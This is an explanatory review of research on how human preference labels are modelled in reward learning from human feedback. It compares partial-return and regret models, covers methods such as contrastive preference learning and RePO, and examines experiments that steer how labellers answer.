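The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The two models did about equally well with 1, 2, 10 and 100 training sets. With 5 and 20 sets, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the other model. Here a reward learned on one map could be useful on another map because the learner had estimated the reward for each event, and those rewards stayed the same.

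### The pairs that were missing

These results depend on the second batch of labels. With only the 1,437 labels from the first batch, the partial-return model's policy had a normalised return of −12.7, far worse than driving at random. The regret model scored 0.999 with the same labels. (The paper gives the size of the second batch as 311, although the total implies 375.)

In the first batch, both segments in every pair had the same number of moves before the round ended, so the labels gave the partial-return model no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. A reward with a constant added for every move would have fitted the labels equally well. The very low score suggests that the van had learned to keep driving instead of finishing its delivery.

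The second batch included segments that ended early. For example, a van in one clip might reach its destination on its third move, for a partial return of −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. In a second clip, it starts one move closer and arrives on its second move, for −1 + 50 = 49. The researchers treated the missing third move as a finished state with a reward of zero. Adding a constant of 2 to the reward for every real move would change the totals to 54 and 53, giving the first clip the higher return. A label on this pair can therefore help to determine the constant.

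The batch also included pairs in which only one van finished its round. To find out which addition mattered, the team removed only the pairs with early endings. The scores went back to −12.7 and 0.999, so those pairs had caused the change.

More labels of the original kind would not have helped the partial-return model. As Rawat points out, comparisons provide information only about the differences in reward that the chosen pairs cover. Knox and colleagues could tell that something had gone wrong because they knew the true reward. They could not have detected it from the loss on the labels, which stays the same whatever constant the learner adds to the reward.

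The failure on the first batch is only weak evidence that people don't judge clips by partial return, because even labels generated by the partial-return model would have left the constant undetermined. The results with both batches compare the two models more fairly, and the gap was much smaller in those results.

### Fixing the constant

Knox and colleagues describe their solution as a stopgap. They set the learned reward to zero after an episode ends and include some segments in which the episode ends early, which gives the reward for every real move a fixed reference point. In tests on synthetic labels, leaving out these segments made the partial-return model worse but had no clear effect on the regret model.

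The solution assumes that nothing after the end of the delivery has any value, but this assumption doesn't come from the labels. A labeller may value finishing early because the van can start another delivery. Part of the benefit of finishing would then appear in the learned reward as an extra penalty for driving.

Other methods also choose a constant, often without explaining why. Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned rewards, and PEBBLE restricts them to a fixed range. Either choice can affect whether the robot tries to finish the task quickly or prolong it, unless all episodes have the same length.

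Another option is to ask people for some absolute judgements as well as comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this for chatbot answers by adding information on whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds. One threshold would fix the constant if the spread of judgements about each answer were known, but the method needs two because it also estimates that spread.

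## When labels based on regret are read as sums of reward

Most algorithms avoid the computation that regret requires by assuming that people judge segments by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what such an algorithm learns if people judge by regret instead. The algorithm learns an estimate of each action's optimal advantage, then treats that estimate as a reward. They found that this mistake often does little harm, which may explain why methods based on partial return work so well even though the assumption predicts human choices poorly.

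### One formula for both models

Both preference models add up one number per step in each segment, then apply the logistic function to the difference between the two totals. In the table, logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

| | Probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 |
|---|---|
| Labeller judges by partial return | logistic(Σ r(s, a) over segment 1 − Σ r(s, a) over segment 2) |
| Labeller judges by regret | logistic(Σ A(s, a) over segment 1 − Σ A(s, a) over segment 2) |
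| What the learner fits | logistic(Σ g(s, a) over segment 1 − Σ g(s, a) over segment 2) |

Here r is the true reward and A is the optimal advantage. The learner adjusts the function g until its predicted probabilities match the labels. Setting g equal to r reproduces the labeller's probabilities if the labeller judges by partial return, and setting g equal to A reproduces them if the labeller judges by regret. The learner runs the same code in both cases and cannot determine from the labels whether it has found r or A.

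A short corridor shows how different regret and summed reward can be. It has three cells, numbered by their distance from an exit, with a wall behind cell 3. Each move a robot makes has a true reward of −1 until it leaves, so the value of a cell is minus its number.

| Move | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the exit, from any cell | −1 | 0 |
| Away from the exit, from cell 1 or 2 | −1 | −2 |
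| Into the wall, from cell 3 | −1 | −1 |

As in the delivery game, each move in the wrong direction costs 2. Bumping into the wall costs only 1.

In one clip, the robot moves twice towards the exit, and in another it moves twice away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but their summed advantages are 0 and −4, so a labeller who judges by regret chooses the first 98 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes partial return can fit this preference only by giving moves away from the exit a lower learned reward than moves towards it. With enough labels, it learns the values in the right-hand column of the table, apart from a constant that comparisons of equally long segments can't determine.

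### Acting on the fitted values

If the estimate is exact, the robot only needs to act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest fitted value in each cell. That action is always the move towards the exit.

An algorithm that treats the fitted values as rewards will instead train a policy to maximise their sum. If the values are exact, this produces the same behaviour. The best action in every state has a value of 0 and no action has a higher value, so the highest possible total is 0. The robot can reach that total only by taking a best action at every step.

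This holds for any discount factor, because discounting a future worth 0 changes nothing. With the true reward, however, a discount factor of 0 makes every move in the corridor worth −1, so the robot has no reason to head for the exit.

The extra training is unnecessary, but easier than usual. The fitted values are an extreme case of reward shaping, since each one shows immediately whether a move was good. Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 grid worlds with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. The algorithm learned faster from values fitted to 100,000 noiseless regret labels than from the true reward (p < 0.00003).

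The fitted values are less useful if the environment changes. Suppose someone replaces the wall behind cell 3 with a second exit. Under the true reward, a robot in cell 3 should leave through it, for a total reward of −1 instead of −3. But the fitted values still assign −1 to that move and 0 to the walk to the original exit, so the robot takes the longer route.

### Walking in circles

Real estimates contain errors, and an error in the undetermined constant can be the most damaging. Suppose the learner adds 1.5 to every value in the corridor. A move towards the exit is now worth 1.5, and a move away from the exit, made from cell 1 or 2, is worth −0.5. The greedy robot still leaves, because the order of the moves hasn't changed. A robot trained to maximise the sum can step back and forth forever and gain 1 per round trip, while leaving from cell 3 earns it only 4.5 in total.

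Conversely, if the best behaviour is to keep going indefinitely, values that are slightly too low will make the robot end the episode to avoid further losses.

Knox and colleagues predicted that whether the trained robot finishes its task would depend on loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If the best loop has a positive total under the fitted values, the robot will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as finishing gives a higher total than continuing. Either bias does harm only when it conflicts with the best behaviour under the true reward.

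The experiment used 90 grid worlds of at most ten cells. In 60 of them the best policy ends the episode, and in the other 30 it never does. For each world, 10, 100 or 1,000 labels based on regret were generated, with and without noise, on segments of one or two moves. The experiment compared acting greedily on the fitted values with training a policy that uses those values as a reward.

The two methods did equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. Of the 75 runs in which they differed, 73 matched the researchers' prediction, and in the other two both policies were close to optimal. When the researchers shifted the fitted values so that the best action in every state was worth exactly 0, the differences disappeared.

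These results are reassuring about how often the mistake matters, but they come from tiny worlds in which a program generated all the labels. The researchers also couldn't say what determines whether the best loop comes out positive or negative, so a developer can't know in advance which bias to expect.

Including segments that continue past the end of an episode, the stopgap described earlier, helps here too. In 30 larger grid worlds, it moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Training on the fitted values as a reward worked poorly without these segments and much better with them, while greedy action was largely unaffected. (Two figure captions in the paper swap the two methods, but the running text of the paper and of its appendix agree on this.)

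Acting greedily relies on people judging by regret, so it isn't always the safer choice. If they judge the corridor by partial return, every move gets the same fitted value and the greedy robot can't choose between them. A robot that treats the values as rewards can still find the exit if the constant is right. Knox and colleagues consider this an advantage of the usual approach, since it can work with either kind of label.

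### Fitting the policy directly

If the labels reveal advantages, a learner can skip the reward and fit a policy straight away. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this using maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy gets credit for varying its actions as well as for its return. An optimal policy then takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. Its action probabilities π(a | s) are tied to the optimal advantage by

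A(s, a) = α log π(a | s),

where α sets how much variety is worth. Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

loss = −log logistic(Σ γ^t α log π(a | s) over the preferred segment − Σ γ^t α log π(a | s) over the other),

where γ is the discount factor and t is the step within the segment.

Suppose the corridor robot moves towards the exit with probability 0.9 and away with probability 0.1, and α and γ are both 1. It would make two moves towards the exit with probability 0.81 and two moves away with probability 0.01. The loss formula uses these to predict that the labeller prefers the first clip with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. If the labeller chose that clip, the loss is 0.01, compared with 0.69 for a robot that moves at random. Reducing the loss makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

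This also removes the problem with the constant. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the learner can't raise the value of every action at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited labels, the labels follow the regret model exactly, and the policy network is flexible enough. The method also requires the labeller's discount factor, which they acknowledge would be hard for people to communicate.

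With limited labels, the method can favour actions that labellers never compared. Suppose a state has three actions and labellers have compared only the first two, choosing each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels no better than one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The method therefore multiplies the rejected segment's sum of log probabilities by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the average loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

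The main experiments on contrastive preference learning used six simulated robot-arm tasks and regret labels computed from an expert policy. The comparison method, P-IQL, fits a reward as if the labels reflected partial return and then trains a policy on it. With 10,000 labels and direct readings of the robot's state, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When it used camera images and the same number of labels, it did about as well as P-IQL on most tasks and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL.

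The labels matched the new method's assumption, but this is less unfair to P-IQL than it sounds because, as in the corridor example, P-IQL would have learned advantages and used them as a well-shaped reward. The experiments therefore mainly show the benefit of skipping reinforcement learning, and provide no evidence about how people judge.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 human labels for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. The table shows benchmark scores, where higher is better. Preference Transformer fits a more elaborate reward before training a policy.

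| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert behaviour | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert behaviour | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suggest that their method did badly on the second dataset because one person had labelled it using rules planned in advance, which may not resemble regret. That is plausible, but the result also shows how badly the method can do when labels don't reflect regret. They also trained a separate model on the human labels and used it to label many more pairs, so the scores depend partly on that model.

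*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method to learn safe behaviour from recorded data. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use it to learn skills from people who have different goals but avoid the same dangers. They note that fitting a reward under the partial-return assumption would have led to an equivalent optimal policy, but they chose the direct method to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

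### Chatbots and the discount factor

In chatbot training, a labeller usually compares two replies to the same prompt. The state is the conversation so far, the action is a whole reply, and each segment is one step long.

If the conversation ends after the reply, the two preference models are identical. A reply's advantage is then its reward minus the value of the prompt, which cancels because both replies share the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues use this to show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models without a separate reward model, is a special case of their method. DPO can therefore be derived from either assumption, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

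The models differ when the conversation continues. Suppose a user asks an unclear question. Guessing is worth 2 now and nothing later, while asking for clarification is worth 0 now and leads to an answer worth 5. Without discounting, the chatbot should ask for clarification.

Developers commonly train the chatbot to maximise the fitted value of its next reply alone, which means setting the discount factor to 0. If labellers judge by partial return, the fitted value is 2 for the guess and 0 for the question, so the chatbot guesses. If they judge by regret, the fitted value is the advantage, which is 2 − 5 = −3 for the guess and 0 for the question, so the same training makes the chatbot ask.

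Knox and colleagues argue that regret gives a more coherent account than partial return of how developers trained systems such as ChatGPT. If preferences reflect partial return, developers ignore later turns for no stated reason. If preferences reflect regret, the fitted value of a reply already includes its effect on later turns, so the discount factor does not matter. The code and the resulting chatbot are the same under both interpretations.

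The discount factor here applies to turns in a conversation. Language models also build each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often with a separate reinforcement-learning procedure, but this is a way to find a high-scoring reply and involves no further contact with the user.

The argument shows what labellers would have to do for the usual training to make sense, but it doesn't show that they do it. A labeller who rates a reply only on how helpful it looks now will still teach the chatbot to guess.

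### Can labellers know the best behaviour?

A labeller who judges by regret must know how well the robot could have done. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) doubt that people can know this in complicated environments. They assume instead that a labeller adds the rewards in a segment to a rough estimate of the reward the robot will get afterwards if it keeps behaving as it has. People could form this estimate by watching the robot. The resulting sum resembles Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return.

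In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) defend regret but change its definition. They cite psychological research showing that people imagine how events will unfold and compare what happened with what could have happened. For example, a person reading half a proof judges it by where it seems to be heading. In their version, regret is the best achievable value minus the value the current policy would obtain after taking the action.

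Suppose a robot moving at random is in cell 2 of the corridor. Its next move takes it either to cell 1, where it will need 6 more moves on average, or to cell 3, where it will need 12.

| How the labeller scores one move from cell 2 | Towards the exit | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 |
| Negated regret, if the robot acts optimally afterwards | 0 | −2 |
| Reward plus expected future (Assmus and colleagues) | −7 | −13 |
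| Negated regret, if the robot carries on at random (Kim and colleagues) | −5 | −11 |

The last two rows have the same gap of 6, so they predict the same choice. Their predictions differ when segments start in different places, because only regret adjusts for the start. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues found that people made about half the adjustment that regret requires, so their choices fell between the two predictions.

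Assmus and colleagues use their preference model to train policies without fitting a reward. They prove that the best segment length involves a trade-off, because judgements of longer segments depend less on the labeller's guess about the future, but people can judge fewer of them in the same time. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the amount of behaviour the labeller could watch. For each of the three robots they tested, at least one of their three segment lengths beat the competing methods on the longest tasks.

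However, their simulated labeller calculated future reward from what the robot went on to collect in the same recording, so it didn't have to guess. Their language-model test compared sentences only by a toxicity score, with no estimate of what would follow. The experiments therefore support the training method but can't show whether people can make the estimates it relies on.

Kim and colleagues tested their method, RePO, on language models. RePO adds a term to DPO's loss that accounts for how far the model that wrote an answer strays from optimal behaviour later in that answer. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. KTO is a rival method based on the psychology of gains and losses.

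| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, win rate | GSM8K maths problems, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9% | 23.4% | 77.3% |
| KTO | 34.7% | 30.4% | 79.7% |
| RePO | 36.6% | 27.1% | 80.5% |

RePO beat DPO on all three tests, but KTO, which doesn't assume that labels are based on regret, either came close to RePO or beat it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard (63.9 to 60.1 per cent) and on a harder set of maths problems (67.4 to 65.5 per cent). The maths comparison also gave RePO an advantage, because the RePO team tuned training settings only for its own method and gave it a learning rate ten times higher than the others.

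Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the answers for the chatbot tests, and the maths labels depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Because no people labelled the training data, the evidence that people judge by regret still comes from the psychological research and from experiments like the delivery game.

Knox and colleagues accept that regret doesn't describe everyone's preferences, but argue that partial return is even less realistic. Under that model, people would ignore where a segment starts, where it ends, and whether luck played a part. The objection from Assmus and colleagues doesn't support partial return, since their model also includes the future. The two groups disagree mainly about which future a person has in mind when comparing segments.

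The labeller's assumptions about how the robot will act after a clip ends can change what the robot learns. Suppose a narrow ledge is the quickest route to a goal, but the robot is still clumsy and would probably fall off. A labeller who imagines perfect control prefers a clip in which the robot steps onto the ledge, while one who imagines it carrying on as it is prefers a clip in which it takes the detour. If the learner treats the second labeller's choices as based on optimal advantages, the robot may keep avoiding the ledge long after it can cross it.

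## Teaching labellers to answer as the algorithm assumes

No preference model describes people perfectly, and researchers usually respond by looking for a better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose control groups supplied the later labels for the delivery game, instead kept the model and changed how people answered so that their labels would fit it.

Training labellers could be useful even if researchers knew exactly how people choose, because the most accurate model of human choices may not be the most convenient. Partial return is quick to compute, while regret labels contain enough information to determine the best policy. If people could learn to answer according to either, developers could pick whichever suited their algorithm.

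Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people use their rewards to compare two clips, without changing the rewards themselves. Someone who thinks a coin is worth a dollar should still think so afterwards. As in the original delivery study, the team taught all subjects the true reward and hid it from the learner. They released three experiments in January 2025 and added two more before publishing the study in 2026.

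### Judging the decision or the outcome

Most of the experiments steered people towards partial return or regret. The last one also used the *change in expected return*, which for a segment with partial return R is

change in expected return = R + V(end) − V(start),

where V is the value of a state under an optimal policy. This is the simpler regret formula with its sign reversed, so in a game without chance it predicts the same choices as regret.

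When the outcome depends partly on luck, as in the earlier tunnel example, a labeller who uses regret judges the driver's decision, while one who uses the change in expected return judges the outcome. The change-in-expected-return model resembles Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, but assumes that the labeller knows how the game works and how to play it best.

### Five experiments

In each experiment, the researchers steered two groups towards different models, left a control group alone, and then looked at two outcomes.

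The first measure was how well the labels fitted the target model when it used the true reward. The researchers calculated the cross-entropy, trying 25 multipliers for the reward and keeping the one that gave the lowest loss. They also counted how often people's labels matched the choice that the target model would make without noise.

The second was whether the labels led to better policies. The researchers randomly divided each group's labels into equal-sized training sets, ten times over, and fitted a reward to each set using the target model. They compared how often the resulting policies were near-optimal (a normalised return above 0.9).

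| What changed | Target model | People (steered / control) | Labels matching the target (control → steered) | Near-optimal policies more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores displayed beside the clips | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | No |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
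| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |
| Wording of the question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

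### Putting the score on the screen

In the first experiment, three groups compared clips from the delivery game. One group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw only the clips. The regret display called regret the "opportunity cost" and also showed the two values used to calculate it, the best possible score from the start and the best possible score given the moves in the clip. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

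Most people used the displayed scores, though about a quarter of the labels didn't match them. The labels also led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did at nearly every training-set size.

Hatgis-Kessell gives the cross-entropy losses in an earlier account, the honours thesis *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions* (2023). Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

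| Preference model | Nothing displayed | Partial return displayed | Regret displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Each display lowered the loss under both models, but more under its own. Displaying regret, for example, cut the loss by 0.13 under the regret model and by 0.07 under the partial-return model.

Some of this general improvement may not be due to the displays. In the thesis, the control group was the original delivery dataset and the other two groups came later, so participants were not randomly assigned to see a display. The published paper describes all its experiments as using random assignment, but its control group also seems to be the original dataset.

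The groups also judged different mixtures of clips. According to the published counts, one clip ended early in about 46 per cent of pairs in the partial-return group, 41 per cent in the regret group and 21 per cent in the control group. Some early endings are collisions with a sheep. The team removed everyone who had ever preferred a collision, so the remaining labels agree with both models on pairs with a collision. A larger share of these pairs lowers the loss whether or not the screen displays a score.

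Showing labellers these numbers is only a test of how far people can be influenced. Calculating the numbers requires the true reward, and a developer who had the true reward would not need to learn it.

### Training people to calculate

In the second experiment, people learned to work out the numbers themselves. Ten learned to calculate a clip's partial return, which was called its "score so far". Another ten learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both clips in a pair started in the same cell, so the clip with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret.

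In the earlier example of a van five moves from its destination, the route over the coins has the higher score so far (0 against −3), but the direct route has the higher maximum final score (46 against 45). Someone trained on partial return should therefore choose the route over the coins, and someone trained on regret should choose the direct route.

In training, people first practised the calculations and received feedback. They labelled six pairs without guidance, read a worked example of the rule, and labelled six more pairs with feedback on each answer. The instructions then warned them against the rival rule. The partial-return group, for example, was told not to favour a van on the grounds that it might score more later. After six final practice pairs, people labelled 50 pairs from a new map without feedback.

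The trained groups also answered a different labelling question. They were asked which path had the higher "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", while the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore tested training and an explicit instruction together. The trained groups' task was also closer to arithmetic than to expressing a preference, because their question had a correct answer.

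People trained to follow partial return or regret did so about 75 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people who saw the numbers on the screen. Training made a bigger difference for partial return, since the control group already followed regret fairly closely. Asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people gave an average answer of 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

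### Better labels, poor policies

Labels from people trained on partial return fitted the partial-return model much better than the control group's did, but the policies learned from those labels were poor. Labels from people trained on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did, as the researchers had expected.

The likely cause is the undetermined constant in the reward. In the original delivery study and the display experiment, the researchers deliberately included pairs that help determine it. In the training experiment, they used mostly random moves to imitate ordinary data collection. In 72 of the 500 pairs, one clip ended early, but the learner needs early endings both at the destination and at a sheep, and random driving may not produce enough of each.

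To test this explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which one van reached its destination early and the other was still driving after three moves. A program labelled these pairs by their partial return under the true reward. With these pairs added, the partial-return learner produced near-optimal policies more often for all three groups and at every training-set size. The regret learner's results hardly changed.

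This supports the explanation, although the added labels also contained no human error. It also means training people to follow a model can't make up for clips that leave the reward undetermined.

The partial-return learner did well, however, with labels from the people trained on *regret*. The researchers suggest that it was learning advantages and using them as a reward, as in the corridor example, but they leave testing this to later work. If they are right, a developer whose algorithm assumes partial return may sometimes get better policies by training labellers to follow the regret model.

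### From one game to another

Developers can give feedback on practice answers only when the reward is known. They could still train people in a simple game with a known reward, then have them label clips from the real task. The third experiment tested this by training people in the delivery game and collecting their labels in the spaceship game. The rewards in the spaceship game are −5 for each move (−15 in an asteroid field), 3 for a gold nugget, and 50 for reaching Earth. Subjects learned these rewards after learning the labelling rule.

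Training labellers on partial return carried over well, with an even higher match rate than in the delivery game. Training them on regret had no measurable effect on how well their labels fitted.

The team blames fatigue. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The difference is statistically significant, but 2.4 is still near the easy end.

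Another of their survey results suggests a simpler explanation. The regret group rated its ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the other group. Adding up three rewards is about as easy in one game as in another, but to find the highest possible final score, people must plan the best route on an unfamiliar map with new costs. The researchers propose teaching people to estimate regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

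There was also little room for improvement. The control group already matched regret 72.9 per cent of the time, and even people who trained and labelled in the same game reached only 75.4 per cent. The trained group matched partial return more often, at 86.3 per cent, although the paper says that the control group followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return. The paper's claim may be true of the cross-entropy loss.

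The regret group's labels led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's, even though they fitted the regret model no better. The labels may have improved in some way that the measures of fit didn't capture, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

The simplest experiment involved no extra training. Each group saw a different question above the clips:

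- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers chose the wording by voting among themselves. One rejected option for partial return asked which path would be better if the task ended right after it. This rejected wording is closer to what the model assumes, because some people might count a van's new position as an immediate outcome.

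The partial-return question raised the match rate by about ten percentage points, a statistically significant increase. The regret question had no significant effect. The paper's summary lists the regret match rate as moving slightly in the intended direction, but the detailed results show that it fell from 69.9 to 68.7 per cent. Both questions led to near-optimal policies more often than the control question.

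The final experiment used the delivery game with random tunnels, where entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it. One group again saw the question about decision-making. The researchers hoped that the question for the change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", would make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up.

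Neither question significantly improved the fit to its own target. But the "start with" question made the labels fit *regret* significantly better than the control group's labels did. People may have thought it was about which moves they would choose themselves, and so about decisions. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers made several comparisons using labels from only 30 people.

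The "start with" question led to near-optimal policies more often when the learner assumed that labellers judged by the change in expected return. The decision-making question helped with larger training sets, but with smaller ones it did the same as the control or worse.

### Did people just learn the reward better?

One objection is that the interventions may only have taught people more about the true reward. People who have spent longer calculating scores should make fewer mistakes, so their labels should fit any sensible model better.

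Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that everyone whose labels they used had already passed a comprehension test. They also argue that if one group understood the reward better, its labels should have the lowest loss under both models. Instead, in the display, same-game training and first question experiments, each steered group's labels had the lowest loss only under that group's target model.

The reply is convincing for the group trained on partial return. That group's labels fitted partial return better than the control group's labels did and fitted regret worse, which a better understanding of the reward would not explain.

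The researchers' argument is less convincing for regret. People who were trained on regret or saw it on the screen gave labels that fitted both models better than the control group's did. The same happened with the decision-making question, though the improvement was small. The researchers show that better understanding can't account for all the differences between the groups, but it could still account for part of the improvement.

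The exclusions are another reason to suspect that regret training also taught people the game, since they had to learn to find the best possible final score. In the same-game training experiment, the team removed 9 of the 19 people recruited for the control group and 9 of the 19 recruited for partial-return training, but only 1 of the 11 recruited for regret training. With so few people, this difference could be luck.

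The trained groups also had more time to learn, since people without the extra training finished in about half the time. A fairer control group would have spent as long practising with the rewards, but without learning a rule for comparing clips.

### Nine or ten people per group

Every group outside the display experiment had only nine or ten people. The significance tests, like those in the original delivery study, treat each person's labels as independent of one another. The groups judged the same pairs, which controls for differences between the clips but not between the people.

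A couple of unusual labellers could therefore produce some of the effects. In the first question experiment, each person supplied about a ninth of the group's labels. If one person's labels matched partial return every time instead of 55 per cent of the time, the group's match rate would rise by 5 percentage points. Two such people could account for nearly all of the effect of the partial-return question.

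The researchers chose 500 pairs based on how many labels they needed to detect the effect of displaying the scores. That effect was large, and a change in wording is likely to have a weaker one, so the lack of a significant result for regret doesn't show that the question made no difference.

The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about labels. The researchers compared curves without a significance test. Dividing the same labels in ten ways shows how much the results depend on the division, but not how much they would change with ten new people. The display experiment had more people, but also the unequal mixture of clips.

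### What remains possible without a true reward

In a real task, developers can't display the scores or correct people's practice answers. They can still train people in a toy game or change the question. Both methods shifted labels towards partial return in these experiments, but neither reliably shifted them towards regret.

A developer who wants regret labels may not need to do much, since people already tend to judge clips by regret. A developer who wants partial-return labels can ask about immediate outcomes, but also needs to include clips that end at different times.

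Developers could also ask both kinds of question and combine the answers. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, labels based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, and labels based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Together, the two kinds of label reveal more about the reward than either does alone, provided the learner knows which model each label follows.

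The experiments can't show what happens when people bring their own values to the task, because the subjects had a table of rewards to add up. Someone judging a robot's manners has no such table. Asking them about immediate outcomes might change what they care about as well as how they answer, and without a true reward nobody could tell the difference. Hatgis-Kessell also warns that the method assumes everyone shares one true reward. If they don't, steering their answers would probably make it harder to learn what they want.

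## Driving and robot studies: labellers' beliefs and the choice of questions

Two people who agree completely on the reward can still label the same pair of clips differently if they disagree about what the robot will do next or how its world works. What a learner can infer from their labels also depends on which pairs they see.

### Trusting the car

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) starts from an example much like the robot on the ledge, in which a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one further inland. Labellers who all want the car to arrive quickly and safely may still choose different clips, depending on how much they trust its driving.

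The *belief-based preference model* keeps the logistic rule but scores each action by its advantage under the policy the labeller expects the car to follow after training. The regret model is the special case in which the labeller expects the car to drive perfectly.

Suppose a robot can stop now for a reward of 0, or carry on and either win 1 or lose 1. A labeller who expects it to win 80 per cent of the time values carrying on at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they prefer the clip in which it carries on. If the trained robot wins only 30 per cent of the time, carrying on is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so stopping would be better.

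The team also asks what labellers *should* believe. For a fixed set of pairs, the ideal beliefs are those whose labels lead to the best policy training can produce. With unlimited error-free labels and a robot that can learn any behaviour, labellers should assume the robot will behave perfectly. If the robot has unreliable motors, they should assume it will behave as well as those motors allow. The team uses this ideal only as a reference point and doesn't propose calculating it in practice.

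### The price of a false belief

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage a false belief can do. Suppose the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, and γ is the discount factor. Then

return after training ≥ return with ideal beliefs − δ / (1 − γ).

In the worst case, the robot is in that state at every step and loses δ each time, for a total discounted loss of δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ). With an error of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 20. A tighter bound also depends on how often the robot visits the state. If it spends 5 per cent of its discounted time there, the loss is at most 1.

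The proof assumes one-step segments, noiseless labels, and a policy that follows every label. The paper extends the bound to several errors by using the largest error, but this fails if the labeller misjudges two actions in the same state. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 7. A labeller who underrates the best action by 2 and overrates the other by 2 values them at 8 and 9 and prefers the worse one. The robot then loses 3 each time it visits that state, although neither error is larger than 2.

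To test the effect of labellers' beliefs in practice, the team built a 7-by-7 grid world with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent was forced to move at random some of the time. A program labelled 100 random runs using the true reward and an assumption about how often the agent would move at random. The agent then learned from these labels by contrastive preference learning. The table shows average returns.

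| Labeller assumes random moves | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% random | Agent: 30% random | Agent: 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents earned their highest return when the labeller had the correct belief about their control. The agent with 10 per cent random moves did better when the labeller assumed perfect control. That assumption lowered the return only for the two clumsiest agents, which learned to walk beside the cliffs and often fell off.

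Even then, the harm was modest. Compared with the correct belief, assuming perfect control gave results 0.37 worse when 30 per cent of the agent's moves were random, and 1.09 worse when 50 per cent were. Assuming that a perfect agent was clumsy gave results between 4.43 and 6.21 worse. In this grid world, underestimating the agent's control did more harm than overestimating it. Beliefs closer to the truth did not always give better results. For the clumsiest agent, labels that assumed 10 per cent random moves led to a worse policy than labels that assumed none.

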